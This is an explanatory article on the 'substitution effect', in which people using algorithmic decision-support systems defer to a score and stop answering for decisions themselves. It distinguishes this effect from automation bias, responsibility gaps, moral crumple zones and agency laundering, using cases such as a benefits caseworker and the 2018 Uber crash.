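# The Substitution Effect: How People Give Up Accountability to Algorithmic Systems

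## What does it mean to give up accountability to an algorithm?

The substitution effect is the tendency of people who make decisions with the help of an algorithmic system to substitute its output for their own judgement and stop seeing themselves as accountable for the decision. An algorithm is a sequence of computational steps that turns input into output. In these systems, the input is records about a person and the output is a score, a ranking or a recommendation. Public agencies, courts, banks and hospitals use them in decisions about benefits, parole, loans and treatment, though a person often still makes the final decision, at least formally.

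Suppose a caseworker in a benefits office opens a claim, sees a high fraud risk score next to the claimant's name, and stops the payment. When the claimant rings a few days later to ask why, she tells him that the system flagged the case.

What she says is true, but it does not answer him. A fraud risk score estimates how likely a claim is to be fraudulent, and nobody has yet found that this claimant lied. *Ethics and algorithmic processes for decision making and decision support* (Jaume-Palasí and Spielkamp, 2017), a working paper for the Berlin organisation AlgorithmWatch, describes the results of such processes as "nothing more than statements of probability". A probability suggests an interpretation, and a person then has to decide what to do about it. In the benefits office, the caseworker made that decision, but her answer leaves it out.

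### Decision support and full automation

The caseworker works with a decision support system, which is software that gives a score, ranking or recommendation to a person who formally decides. Under full automation, the same software would stop the payment without a caseworker. This difference can matter a good deal in law. The Council of Europe's *Algorithms and Human Rights* (2018), a study by a committee of experts, describes a draft revision of the European data protection convention. Under the draft, nobody should face a significant decision based solely on automated processing unless someone has considered their views. An office that keeps a caseworker involved can argue that its decisions are not based "solely" on automated processing.

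According to the same study, the line may not hold in practice, because people who formally decide may "rubber stamp" what the software has prepared when they lack the time, context or skills to judge the individual case. The study also claims that no human being will be able to give a reasoned argument for the decision under either arrangement, which seems too strong. A caseworker with the file, an hour and some training can give reasons, though whether she does has to be checked office by office. *Human supervision and decision support systems* (2024), a literature review from LINC, the lab of the French data protection authority, states that procedures combining people and algorithms work only if the human decision-maker can fully assess the output.

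Full automation and decision support also put accountability at risk in different ways. When software replaces the people who were accountable, accountability may disappear with them. According to *Between Randomness and Arbitrariness* (2024), this displacement has led to a growing number of harms for which no one is accountable. In the benefits office, the caseworker is still at her desk and her name is on the letter. But *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (2026) points out that an operator can remain responsible for the final decision while using the system changes what she pays attention to, how confident she is and where responsibility seems to lie.

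### Four notions that people run together

In ordinary speech "responsibility" covers at least four things, and the caseworker can lose one of them while keeping the others.

Causal responsibility is the part a person played in bringing about an outcome. The caseworker has some, because the payment would have gone out if she had done nothing. So do the developers who built the model, the clerks who compiled the records, and whoever decided what counts as a high score. Yeung (2018), in *A study of the implications of advanced digital technologies (including AI systems)*, a draft written for the Council of Europe, notes that complex systems spread causal responsibility over so many people and components that causation becomes mere influence. Jaume-Palasí and Spielkamp argue that the software has no causal responsibility, because too many people shape an automated procedure for it to be treated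 as a cause in its own right. It is simpler to say that the score affected the outcome, but only through what people did with it.

Felt responsibility is how far a person regards an outcome as her own doing, which may not match how much she actually influenced it. A caseworker may feel deeply responsible for a decision she barely influenced, or feel little responsibility for one that she alone could have prevented. MIT Sloan Management Review's *How AI Skews Our Sense of Responsibility* reports growing evidence that AI lowers users' sense of responsibility for the consequences of decisions they make with it.

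Legal liability determines who must compensate the victim or repair the harm, and it does not always depend on fault. Yeung observes that responsibility for human rights violations is generally strict, so a victim who proves the violation does not also have to show that anyone was careless. The benefits agency might therefore owe the claimant a remedy even if no one there has explained the decision to him. Conversely, the caseworker can owe her supervisor an explanation when no court would order her to pay anything.

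Accountability, the last of the four, is the duty to explain and justify a decision to someone who can question it and impose consequences. The substitution effect erodes accountability more directly than it does the other three.

### Accountability as a practice

Deborah Johnson, in *Algorithmic Accountability in the Making* (2022), builds on Mark Bovens's work on public accountability. Bovens defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor must explain and justify their conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. A forum can be a court, a regulator, a company's customers or a friend whose secret the actor has given away. The caseworker faces several forums at once. The claimant can question her and appeal, her supervisor can discipline her, and a tribunal can overturn the decision.

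Johnson, a philosopher of technology, thinks this definition describes accountability only where it is already well established, because it assumes that the actor and the forum agree that the actor owes an explanation. Suppose a president believes that he owes the public nothing. Read strictly, the definition implies that he is not accountable, so nobody could ever defy accountability, which seems wrong. Johnson therefore treats accountability as a social practice for constraining power, in which people ask for an explanation, listen to it, test it, and impose sanctions if they find it inadequate. The practice can rest on law or on unspoken norms, and it can be only partly established, as when one side demands reasons that the other refuses to give.

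A practice also depends on people performing it. Each time someone calls an actor to account and gets an explanation, the exchange reinforces the belief that the actor owed one. Even an evasive explanation has this effect. Johnson's example is Richard Nixon, who went through the ritual of accountability for the Watergate break-in by saying he was "responsible but not to blame".

The caseworker's reply to the claimant is a performance of this sort. She takes the call and offers something that sounds like a reason. Johnson does not discuss such a case, but her account suggests how such replies, if repeated, change what counts as an adequate explanation. Norms about this grow out of the explanations that forums accept. If claimants hang up satisfied, and supervisors write "flagged by system" in the file and move on, then what began as one caseworker's habit becomes the standard for everyone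 in that office, and a reference to the system is accepted as an adequate answer.

Johnson holds that algorithms cannot be actors in an accountability practice, because they cannot have beliefs or obligations, explain their behaviour, respond to interrogation or face consequences. Part of this list is out of date, since software built on a language model can now produce a fluent explanation of a score and reply to follow-up questions. Johnson anticipates this point in a note, where she describes talk of an algorithm's obligation to explain itself as metaphorical. The software also still faces no consequences for a poor explanation, and a forum that can impose none has little influence over what it is told. The phrase "giving up accountability to an algorithm" is therefore misleading in one respect, because the system cannot take on the caseworker's duty to answer even if she gives it up.

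### The three steps

The substitution effect is present when all of the following hold:

1. A person acts on a system's output.
2. She stops forming a judgement of her own that she could defend.
3. When someone asks for her reasons, she points to the system.

Acting on an algorithm's output is by itself ordinary reliance. A doctor who reads a laboratory result does not repeat the test, but she can still explain why she prescribed a drug. A caseworker who uses risk scores to choose which files to open first relies on the system in the same harmless way, as long as she then reads the files.

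Jaume-Palasí and Spielkamp argue that a person has control over her actions only when she can give reasons for them, and that we should examine her convictions, reasons and actions together to see whether they cohere. *Artificial intelligence and algorithmic irresponsibility*, an essay in The Conversation, similarly argues that a choice without judgement is closer to a reaction, and that the judgement in a choice allows people to attribute responsibility for it. The caseworker does not need to have written a long justification for each claim. A fair test is whether she could say what in the file would have led her to let the payment through. If nothing would have, she was not judging the claim.

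Giving up accountability is a matter of degree, as Jaume-Palasí and Spielkamp argue about responsibility in general. A caseworker who has four minutes per file, or whose manager disapproves of every override (a decision that departs from the system's recommendation), has less room to judge than a colleague without these constraints, so she deserves less of the blame.

The effect is complete when a person answers for a decision by pointing to the system, but this can be seen only when somebody asks about the decision, and many claimants never call. The full effect is therefore hard to observe. A study that counts how often people follow advice records only what they did, and cannot show by itself whether they had reasons or what they would have said if challenged. Two better-known ideas also cover only part of the effect. Automation bias is the tendency to follow automated advice even when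 other available information shows it to be wrong. *Responsibility and automated decision making* (2023), on the Blog of the APA, describes the other, a responsibility gap, as a harm for which no one had the control and knowledge that moral responsibility requires.

The caseworker usually remains formally accountable, and the agency's rules still name her as the person who decides. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) argues that such rules leave frontline staff answerable even for errors caused by the system's design, over which they have very little say. The institution is also accountable on paper. Johnson cites a 2017 statement by the Association for Computing Machinery, a professional society, that institutions should be responsible for the decisions of the algorithms they use, even when they cannot explain in detail how the algorithms produce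 their results. Giving up accountability therefore means that a person stops carrying out a duty to answer that they still hold.

### Some harder cases

A second caseworker might see the same score and also stop the payment, but only after opening the file and finding two recent payslips, although the claimant declared no earnings. When he rings, she tells him about the payslips, and he can reply that they belong to his brother. She has taken the same action as the first caseworker, with the same result, but there is no substitution effect because she made a judgement and defends it as her own.

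In another version of the case, her reason is weaker. She found nothing in the file either way, but she knows that most claims with a score this high turned out to be fraudulent when her office checked them last year, and the rules allow a short hold while someone investigates. She too mentions the system, but she gives a reason for trusting it, and the claimant can challenge that reason, for instance by asking who did the checking. Under the definition, she has not let the output replace her judgement, because she has judged how far to rely on it. She may still not have done enough. The Council of Europe study holds that the right to an effective remedy includes a right to a reasoned and individual decision, and a decision based on the system's success rate with other people's claims is not obviously individual.

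A third caseworker overrides the score on a whim in one case out of five. The substitution effect is absent in those cases because she does not act on the output. But she is no more accountable, since she has no reasons to give and cannot even point to the system. This matters because an agency might count overrides as evidence that its staff think for themselves. By that measure, she would look more independent than a careful colleague who read every file and agreed with the score.

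Systems that generate their own explanations raise another difficulty, because a caseworker may read out to the claimant reasons that the software wrote. Those reasons become her own if she has checked them against the file and would stand by them. Otherwise, she is still pointing to the system, even though her answer is longer.

### The phrase

"Substitution effect" is rarely used in this sense. Most people who know the term know it from economics, where it means that consumers buy more of what has become relatively cheaper. When the price of coffee rises, for example, some of them switch to tea. The two senses are loosely similar, since reading a score takes less effort than reading a file. But a shopper who switches to tea still makes her own choice, and the economic term doesn't imply that she owes anyone an explanation.

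No one appears to have coined the phrase for decisions that people make with algorithms. It does not occur in Johnson's essay, the Council of Europe study or the AlgorithmWatch paper, although all three discuss the behaviour or its setting. Two other terms are close in meaning but not quite the same. Yeung quotes a 2005 passage in which Johnson and a co-author, Powers, imagine air traffic controllers who find it morally safer to leave an automated system alone than to intervene, and call this "a flight from responsibility". That term describes a motive, the wish to avoid blame for intervening, which the caseworker may not have; she may simply be busy. *Towards Accountability in the Use of Artificial Intelligence for Public Administrations* (2021) uses "imperfect delegation" to cover distributed responsibility, induced acceptance and acceptance through ignorance. This term is broader, because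 responsibility can be distributed among many people who have each judged with care.

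## How does the substitution effect differ from automation bias, responsibility gaps and blame shifting?

Researchers in several fields have terms for behaviour similar to the caseworker's. The terms overlap, but each refers to a different failure, and evidence about one is often weak evidence about another.

### Automation bias

*What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) takes one standard definition of automation bias from a 1998 study of pilots by Mosier and colleagues. The definition covers the errors people make when they use automated cues as a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing", where a heuristic is a mental shortcut. For example, a pilot stops scanning the instruments and waits for an alert.

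*Automation*, Skitka's report on experiments for NASA, describes two kinds of error that result from automation bias. People make an omission error when they miss a problem because the automated aid failed to detect it. They make a commission error when they follow the aid's directive without checking other information, or despite information that contradicts it. In the benefits office, the caseworker makes an omission error if she approves a claim with an obviously forged payslip because the score was low. She makes a commission error if she stops a payment even though a letter in the file explains the oddity that raised the score.

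Jovchevski and colleagues stress that a decision shows automation bias only if contrary evidence was within the person's reach. For example, a pilot who follows a wrong navigation instruction shows automation bias if his instruments reveal the discrepancy, but not if he has nothing to contradict the instruction. They also exclude cases where the person had no reasonable chance to check for such evidence. Their example is Lavender, a system that the Israeli military used during the Gaza war to list potential targets. Analysts reportedly spent only a few seconds on some approvals. To the extent that the analysts had no time to verify a target, Jovchevski and colleagues class the resulting killings as misuse of the system, not as automation bias.

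The substitution effect can occur without contrary evidence or even a mistake. Suppose the claim that the first caseworker stopped was fraudulent, and the file held nothing in the claimant's favour. She ignored no evidence, but the only reason she can give for stopping the payment is that the score was high.

Automation bias can also occur without the substitution effect. Jovchevski and colleagues distinguish a weak form, in which the person never consults the contrary evidence, from a strong form, in which she sees it and defers to the system anyway. The weak form is a kind of negligence and resembles what human factors researchers call complacency. Parasuraman and Manzey, in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, treat complacency and automation bias as overlapping results of how people allocate attention. In one of Jovchevski and colleagues' examples of the strong form, a loan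 officer judges that a small-business applicant with irregular but legitimate income is probably creditworthy, though he is not confident. An AI system labels her high-risk. He knows its training data contain too few people with such incomes, but he follows it anyway and writes down that it has usually been accurate.

The substitution effect is absent here, as it was for the caseworker who relied on her office's record of past scores. The officer's reason is bad because he knew why the system might fail in this case, but it is his own reason, and the applicant can challenge it.

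Jovchevski and colleagues argue that overtrust depends on how reliable the system actually is, even if deferring seems rational to someone who doubts his own judgement. This fits the loan officer, who knew about the flaw, but it fits less well with an experiment they cite, in which pathologists sometimes dropped their own estimate for the AI's. Some of those switches corrected an error and others introduced one. Only the harmful switches count as bias, but a pathologist could hardly have told which were harmful at the time, and whether someone can answer for a decision should not depend on how it turned out.

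People also follow systems they do not trust. Jovchevski and colleagues cite a survey of Canadian judges and lawyers, many of whom doubted that risk assessment tools predict behaviour well but preferred to use them because the tools lowered the professional risk of a decision. The paper does not class this as automation bias, because it does not involve overtrust. It is closer to the substitution effect, but is an example of it only if a judge then cites the score in place of reasons.

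### Responsibility gaps

Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, starts from the principle that people are responsible only for what they can control. The manual for an ordinary machine specifies what the machine will do, so an operator who follows it accepts responsibility for the results. If the machine does something else, the manufacturer is at fault. But a machine that learns changes its own rules while it is in use, so neither the manufacturer nor the operator can predict what it will do. Matthias argues that when such a machine causes harm, nobody had enough control over it to be justly held responsible.

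One of his examples is a lift system that adapts to the traffic in an office tower. It leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, so he misses a meeting and his company loses money. This is a responsibility gap without the substitution effect, because it was no one's job to decide where each lift should go that morning.

The caseworker, by contrast, may not understand the model, but she can open the file, ask the claimant for documents or let the payment through. Matthias considers a similar position in a footnote about a system that diagnoses lung cancer from microscope images. He grants that a human expert could close the responsibility gap by verifying each diagnosis and taking responsibility for it, but he sets this aside because the system is meant for places without such an expert. In decision support an expert is available, so when she stops checking, the apparent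 gap results from someone neglecting a duty.

If her manager allows four minutes per claim, she may have too little control for anyone to blame her fairly. That alone does not create a responsibility gap, because somebody chose the four-minute limit. Rubel, Castro and Pham (2021), in *Agency Laundering and Information Technologies*, make a similar argument about another of Matthias's examples, a robot toy that learns to run faster and injures a child. Matthias asks who controlled the toy's running, while they ask who sold a fast, unpredictable object for use around toddlers and whether the maker had tested it for that use. They leave open whether genuine gaps exist, but their argument suggests that many apparent gaps shrink once we consider the decision to deploy a system as well as its behaviour.

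Later writers use "responsibility gap" more broadly. *Responsibility Gaps* defines a gap as a mismatch between the responsibility we can assign under our theories and the amount we strongly intuit someone should bear. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021) separate gaps in culpability, which were Matthias's concern, from gaps in moral accountability, public accountability and active responsibility. In these terms, the substitution effect can produce a gap in public accountability, because an agency has made a decision that none of its staff can explain. The claimant is then complaining that he got no explanation, and he may not want anyone punished. Some philosophers argue that certain gaps are welcome when nobody could fairly bear the responsibility, but that argument does not apply here because the caseworker could fairly bear it.

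### The moral crumple zone

Sometimes many people share responsibility for a failure, but only one of them is blamed. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) uses the term "moral crumple zone" for cases in which people misattribute responsibility for an action to a human who had limited control over an automated system. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Similarly, the nearest operator absorbs the blame, which protects the technology's reputation. Elish describes public perceptions of fault, not legal liability, although she expects these perceptions to influence the law.

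Her main example is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. A relief valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level, so the operators inferred it from another tank, which stayed full. Believing that too much water was flowing, they shut off the emergency pumps that the automatic safety system had started. The *Los Angeles Times* blamed the accident mainly on human error in a headline, and a presidential commission wrote that without human failures it would have been a minor incident. The commission also found systemic problems at the plant. Managers had known for weeks that a pipe kept clogging but kept the reactor running.

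The operators in that control room overrode the automation based on their own judgement, which was wrong largely because the instrument readings were misleading. This is a crumple zone without the substitution effect, because the operators did not let the system decide.

Elish adds that the rules around a system can produce a crumple zone, so it is more than an ordinary search for a scapegoat. Certification standards treat an aircraft's autopilot as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over. Before Air France Flight 447 crashed in 2009, ice blocked its airspeed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots then stalled the aircraft. The autopilot had not malfunctioned by those standards, which left the crew as the only component that could have failed.

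Operators do not always take the blame. In the 1980s, a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave several patients massive overdoses after technicians typed commands too quickly, but the press blamed the computer and the lawsuits targeted the manufacturer. Elish points out that the public heard about the accidents nearly two years after the first overdose, when investigators had already traced the fault to the software. In a benefits office, a substitution effect could likewise occur without a crumple zone if the agency apologises for a "computer error" and nobody asks whether the caseworker opened the file.

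### Agency laundering

Rubel, Castro and Pham describe a way of using a system to hide what one has done. On their definition, an agent launders their agency when:

1. The agent is morally responsible for some matter.
2. The agent gives a process, person or other entity a part in causing what happens in that matter.
3. The agent presents this go-between, openly or by implication, as neutral, relevant, reliable or the like.
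4. The agent thereby obscures how much they themselves caused.
5. As a result, the agent fails to account adequately for events that they are responsible for.

Their basic example involves no technology. A university department chair wants to abolish a subject and has the power to do it, but fears the anger of the colleagues who teach it. So the chair hands the question to a committee of people known to favour abolition, and when the colleagues complain, replies that the committee decided. In a second version, the chair expects the same result but delegates because departments ought to govern themselves democratically. That chair isn't laundering anything, because the chair only has to explain the decision to delegate, and can do so.

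The fifth condition matters most to Rubel and colleagues. A launderer misleads people, but the deeper wrong is that others can no longer demand the launderer's reasons. The claimant also loses this ability when the caseworker tells him that the system flagged his case. The caseworker, however, formed no judgement and so is not concealing reasons as the scheming chair does.

Companies can launder too. Uber's app used to encourage drivers to work by predicting "surge" pricing, when fares rise because demand exceeds supply. If enough drivers responded, the higher fares disappeared. Travis Kalanick, then the chief executive, said, "We are not setting the price. The market is setting the price." Rubel and colleagues count this as laundering because Uber had designed both the pricing and the prompts. They do not count the app's reminders that a driver is close to an earnings goal, which may be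 manipulative, because Uber was open about using them. Neither case involves the substitution effect, because Uber's managers had judged carefully what they wanted the software to do.

The two problems can occur together in a public agency. Houston's school district dismissed teachers based on EVAAS, a scoring system that estimates a teacher's effect from pupils' test results. The district defended it as a reliable measure of pupils' progress. Rubel and colleagues note that pupils' progress is not the same as a teacher's contribution to it, and that nobody could check one score without recalculating all the others. The district laundered its responsibility for the dismissals. An official who signed a dismissal and could say nothing about the teacher beyond the score would also show the substitution effect.

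In *Loomis*, a judge mentioned a defendant's score from COMPAS, a tool that estimates the risk of reoffending, but also gave his own reasons based on the man's conduct and history. Wisconsin's supreme court upheld the sentence because those other factors supported it independently. Rubel and colleagues conclude that the court did not launder its agency. But they concede that the judge may have been confabulating, meaning that he sincerely gave reasons for a conclusion he had already taken from the score. If so, he acted on the output without a judgement of his own, and nobody could tell from the reasons he gave. The definition of the substitution effect would not cover him, because he never points to the system.

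Rubel and colleagues do not settle whether laundering has to be intentional, though they think their definition is compatible with doing it inadvertently. If it can be inadvertent, the caseworker's reply to the claimant may qualify, since it makes the score look like the decision-maker. A more candid caseworker who said, "I didn't read your file, I just went with the score," would not qualify, because she would have obscured nothing. The claimant would still have no reasons that he could dispute.

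### Displacement, outsourcing, sinks and a myth

The psychologist Albert Bandura used the term "displacement of responsibility" for one way people disengage from their own moral standards. They see their actions as dictated by an authority, so they do not feel personally responsible for them. This can happen without an algorithm, as when a soldier says he only followed orders. Because the idea concerns felt responsibility, a caseworker who defers to the score every day but feels guilty about the claims she stopped is not displacing responsibility.

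Skitka's report contains some evidence that the feeling and the errors are correlated. Students flew a simulated aircraft with an automated aid, knowing that the aid could be wrong and that their other instruments were always right. Those who agreed more strongly afterwards that the aid had let them "off-load responsibility" had made more errors of both kinds. However, only 39 students answered, and because they did so after the flights, some may have been explaining their mistakes to themselves.

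Rumman Chowdhury, a data scientist, coined "moral outsourcing" to describe blaming technology for harms that its makers or users caused. For example, people get angry at machines for "taking jobs" when companies chose to install the machines and dismiss the staff. People who blame technology this way often had no decision to make, whereas the substitution effect concerns someone who did. A decision-maker can also outsource blame without the substitution effect. A caseworker might read a file, stop a payment for reasons she could defend, and then blame the computer to avoid an argument. She would be outsourcing the blame without having substituted the computer's score for her own judgement.

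Dan Davies, in *The Unaccountability Machine* (2024), describes "accountability sinks", arrangements that break the link between the people who make decisions and the people who live with the results. Both software and rule books can do this. Suppose the benefits agency lets the software stop payments automatically and employs call centre staff who can only read out the outcome. This is an accountability sink, but the staff have not given up a judgement, because the agency never gave them a decision to make.

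The "substitution myth" has little in common with the substitution effect beyond the word "substitution". *De-skilling, Cognitive Offloading, and Misplaced Responsibilities* (2025) defines it as the assumption that automation can replace human tasks directly without fundamentally changing the system around them. Dekker and Woods (2002), in *MABA-MABA or Abracadabra?*, criticize engineers' lists of what "men are better at" and "machines are better at". They argue that dividing tasks by such lists fails because automation transforms the work and people have to adapt their skills and routines. For example, somebody must now supervise the machine, as *Detecting Occurrences of the "Substitution Myth"* points out. *Disentangling Innovation Practices in Automation-Adopting Organizations* (2026) cites research that found such misconceptions even in workplaces known for advanced automation.

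The myth is a mistake planners make about work, and it can help cause the substitution effect, which appears later in the work itself. A manager who thinks the score simply takes over the job of spotting fraud will see no need to give caseworkers time to check it. But an agency can reject the myth, budget generously for checking, and still have staff who follow the score without opening the file.

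### Deferring to the system and taking the blame for it

The substitution effect and the moral crumple zone can occur in the same case, even though a person gives up responsibility in the first and others assign her too much in the second, because they happen at different times. The caseworker stops acting as the decider when the score appears on her screen, and others treat her as the decider later, when something goes wrong.

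Suppose the claimant got his high score because the software had merged his records with another man's, and a newspaper reports the error. The agency replies that the system only makes recommendations and that a trained member of staff decides every claim, which is true on paper. The staff member whose name is on the letter says that the system flagged the case, but this time nobody accepts that answer.

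She deserves some of the blame, because ten minutes with the file might have revealed two different dates of birth, but she is not to blame for the merged records or for a workload that made ten minutes hard to find. She controlled only part of the outcome. The substitution effect describes what she did with that part, and the crumple zone forms when the agency also blames her for the parts that others controlled. Rubel and colleagues note that keeping a human in the loop can itself be a way of laundering agency, as it would be if the agency kept her in the job mainly so that it could say a person decides.

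A fatal crash in Arizona in March 2018 shows how this can happen outside an office. A self-driving Uber test car struck and killed a pedestrian. A safety driver was at the wheel to monitor the car and take over in an emergency, but video showed her glancing down before the impact. The local police chief soon suggested that Uber was probably not at fault and would not rule out charges against the driver. Two months later, as Elish recounts, federal investigators reported that the software had failed to recognise the pedestrian and that the car's automatic braking was switched off while it drove itself. The driver appears to have relied on the car to watch the road instead of watching it herself. That fits the first part of the substitution effect, though Elish's account does not show how the driver answered for her lapse afterwards. Early coverage treated that lapse as the cause of the crash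 and gave less attention to the people who had disabled the automatic braking.

The table sets the notions side by side.

| Notion | Who gives up responsibility? | Is it deliberate? | Could a human have decided otherwise? | Who takes the blame? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Substitution effect | The person who formally decides | Usually not; haste or habit is enough | Yes, though workload and pressure may leave little room | The system, when the person answers; often the person, if the case becomes a scandal |
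| Automation bias | Perhaps no one; the person misuses evidence | No, although in the strong form she knowingly follows the system | Yes, because contrary evidence was within reach | Usually the person who followed the advice |
| Responsibility gap | No one, because no one had enough control to begin with | No | No | No one, if people are fair |
| Moral crumple zone | Designers, managers and regulators, who escape their share | Sometimes | The operator only to a limited extent; others had more control | The nearest operator |
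| Agency laundering | Whoever brings in the system or committee | Typically, though it may be possible by accident | Yes | The system or committee |
| Displacement of responsibility | A person who acts under an authority | Not necessarily | Usually | The authority, in that person's mind |
| Moral outsourcing | The makers or users of a technology | Sometimes | Yes | The technology |
| Accountability sink | Decision-makers behind a rule or process | Sometimes | Yes, but often not the staff whom the public can reach | The rule or process, and so nobody in particular |
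| Substitution myth | No one; it is a false belief about work | No | Yes, planners could have allowed for the new work | Often the operators, when the plan fails |

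## Why do people hand their judgement and their answerability to a system?

The caseworker probably stopped judging claims little by little. She found few surprises when she checked the score, she came to trust it more than her own impression, her manager left her little time to disagree with it, and following it became the safer choice if a case went wrong. Researchers have mostly studied these causes one at a time, so the order given here is a plausible reconstruction.

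### Checking stops paying off

Suppose that two in every hundred of the software's fraud flags are wrong, and that a caseworker can always spot a wrong one by reading the file for ten minutes. If she reads every flagged file, she goes through 50 files on average to find one error, which takes more than eight hours. The other 49 only confirm the flag, and her queue grows while she reads them.

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge wrote that even a highly motivated person cannot keep watching for more than about half an hour when very little happens. Yet automation often leaves people with this task. They must also judge whether the computer's decisions are acceptable, even though their employer may have installed the computer because human judgement was not good enough.

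Later researchers named this the control problem. *Advisory algorithms, automation bias and liability rules* (Obidzinski and Oytana, 2025) takes its definition from Zerilli and colleagues, who describe people's tendency to become "complacent, over-reliant or unduly diffident" when they supervise a reliable system. Complacency here means that someone stops monitoring a system because they assume it is working. According to *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, this happens when people have several tasks at once and their manual work competes with the automated task for attention. A heavy workload alone is not enough, because people tend to keep watching a system they consider unreliable.

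Improving the software can make its remaining errors harder to catch. If one flag in three were wrong, a caseworker would learn within a day to read the files, but if one in fifty is wrong, she may go a week without encountering a mistake. This is one reason some researchers would keep such tools out of high-stakes decisions until the tools clearly outperform people.

Parasuraman and Manzey's review found the same tendencies in experts and novices, and training did little to remove them. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in medical diagnosis, describes a trial in which physicians trained in AI literacy were still misled by wrong advice. Training has helped in at least one case. Chugunova and Sele (2020), in *We and It*, review 118 experiments on how people interact with machines, including one in which practice at dividing attention between tasks reduced automation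 bias. A general warning is less useful, because the caseworker already knows that the software can err but doesn't know which of today's files to open.

In Obidzinski and Oytana's model, a user who overrates the software's accuracy puts too little effort into deciding what to do about a score, as well as into checking the facts. Even if software correctly predicts that a patient has cancer, for example, the doctor still has to work out whether intensive treatment would benefit the patient.

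### Why a number looks neutral

If a colleague has a hunch that a claimant is lying, the caseworker may suspect the colleague of bias. She is less likely to suspect bias in an algorithm's score of 87. Ozer, Waggoner and Kennedy report in *The Paradox of Algorithms and Blame on Public Decision-makers* that critics call this false objectivity "math washing". They also cite the legal scholar Harry Surden, who warns of false precision, where a score looks exact but its practical meaning is unclear.

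Experiments partly support the worry. In one that Chugunova and Sele describe, people working on a legal case received correct advice from a human and incorrect advice from an algorithm. They very often relied on the algorithm, particularly when its advice came as a set of formal rules. However, whether people believe an algorithm is neutral depends on the task. *Computer Says No* (2021) describes a study in which people rated an algorithm and a human manager as equally fair on mechanical tasks, and assumed that the algorithm was unbiased because it applied the same rules to every worker. They thought the algorithm was unfair when it judged work performance, because it could not allow for somebody having a bad day.

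Fraud detection combines mechanical tasks, such as comparing declared earnings with bank records, with judgements, such as deciding whether a claimant meant to deceive. A single score can make the whole decision look mechanical.

An algorithmic recommendation can conceal a policy choice. Albright (2025) distinguishes predictions from recommendations in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*. A prediction might be a 30% chance of fraud. To turn it into a recommendation, somebody has to decide how high a chance justifies stopping a payment, and two offices with identical predictions could reasonably choose different cut-offs. If a caseworker sees only the words "high risk", her managers' choice of cut-off looks like a finding about the claimant.

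In *Automating Inequality*, Virginia Eubanks describes how this authority affected child protection staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. They were supposed to use their own estimates of the risk to a child, but felt tempted to adjust those estimates to match the software's. However, Obidzinski and Oytana cite a 2022 study by Fogliato and colleagues in which child protection workers changed some decisions when they had an algorithm's risk assessment, but showed neither significant automation bias nor significant aversion to the tool.

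### What the organisation arranges

A caseworker who doubts the number still has to work with the time, training and instructions her office gives her. In *Towards Accountability in the Use of Artificial Intelligence for Public Administrations*, Loi and Spielkamp analyse her situation as a form of delegation. Under ideal delegation, a person hands a task to software that does only what she intends. She also fully understands how relying on it affects her own beliefs, and so she remains responsible for everything it does. Loi and Spielkamp call departures from this ideal "imperfect delegation" and describe three forms.

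*Distributed responsibility* arises when other people's choices shape how someone uses a system. Loi and Spielkamp imagine a recruiter who rates applicants with software that scans their CVs. Her managers encourage her to use it for every applicant, have not trained her in its limits, and leave her little time to assess candidates herself. With different training, incentives or deadlines, she would use it less, so her managers share responsibility for her reliance on it. If the software treats an applicant unfairly, it is hard to say who should answer for it or be sanctioned.

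*Induced acceptance* means accepting a system because the alternatives are worse, even though it was built for goals that differ from one's own. Loi and Spielkamp's example is a woman who uses a social network because all her friends do. Its designers want to maximise her time on the screen, while she would be happier spending that time outside with her friends. Similarly, a caseworker in a benefits office cannot choose her software, and the supplier might have tuned it to recover as much money as possible, although her job is to pay people what they are owed.

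*Acceptance through ignorance* means relying on a system without understanding it well enough to decide whether to do so. For example, a man on a dating app agrees to an experiment he does not understand, and the app gives him the match it calculates to be the worst available. He finds a partner this way because his idea of the ideal partner was misguided. He is better off, but he did not control what happened. Loi and Spielkamp also place complacency and automation bias in this category, because people who realised what was influencing them would not use the system in the same way.

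An answer given in good faith can still be inadequate because the person didn't know something important. The recruiter can truthfully say that the ratings seemed the fairest and most accurate method in the time she had. This is her own reason, unlike "the system flagged it". But nobody had told her that the software was unsuitable for this vacancy, so a rejected applicant should not accept her reason.

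An employer who orders staff to use a system combines distributed responsibility with induced acceptance. Colleagues who share responsibility as equals can all keep control, but a caseworker under orders cannot. The order also limits whom the public can question. Loi and Spielkamp note that a rejected candidate may be entitled to an explanation from the recruiter, but not from the recruiter's boss. Likewise, the claimant can ring the caseworker but not the manager who allowed her four minutes per file. The time limit also affects how the caseworker thinks. Chugunova and Sele report that automation bias is more likely when people are short of time, have several things to do, or face a complex task.

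### When following is the safer choice

Now suppose the caseworker has time to read the file and concludes that the score is probably wrong. She may still follow it if she expects more blame for wrongly overriding the system than for wrongly following it.

Let the blame be 2 if she follows the system and is wrong, so that an honest claimant loses his payment. Let it be 10 if she overrides the system and is wrong, so that a fraudster gets paid. Call the probability that the system is wrong, given everything she knows, *p*. Her expected blame is then:

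- 2 × *p* if she follows the system
- 10 × (1 − *p*) if she overrides it

Overriding brings less expected blame only when 10 × (1 − *p*) is smaller than 2 × *p*, which means that *p* must exceed 10/12, or about 83%. If both mistakes brought equal blame, the threshold would be 50%. In general, where *F* is the blame for wrongly following and *O* the blame for wrongly overriding, she overrides only when

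*p* > *O* / (*F* + *O*)

Only the ratio matters, so blame of 1 and 5 gives the same threshold as blame of 2 and 10.

Suppose a caseworker has a hundred files in which she is 70% sure that the score is wrong. If she follows the system every time, she can expect 70 mistakes and, at 2 units of blame each, 140 units. If she overrides it every time, she can expect 30 mistakes but 300 units of blame, because each one brings her 10. Following the system therefore protects her, even though it is wrong more than twice as often. When one of those claimants calls, she can hardly tell him that she thought the score was probably wrong, so the score is the only reason she can give.

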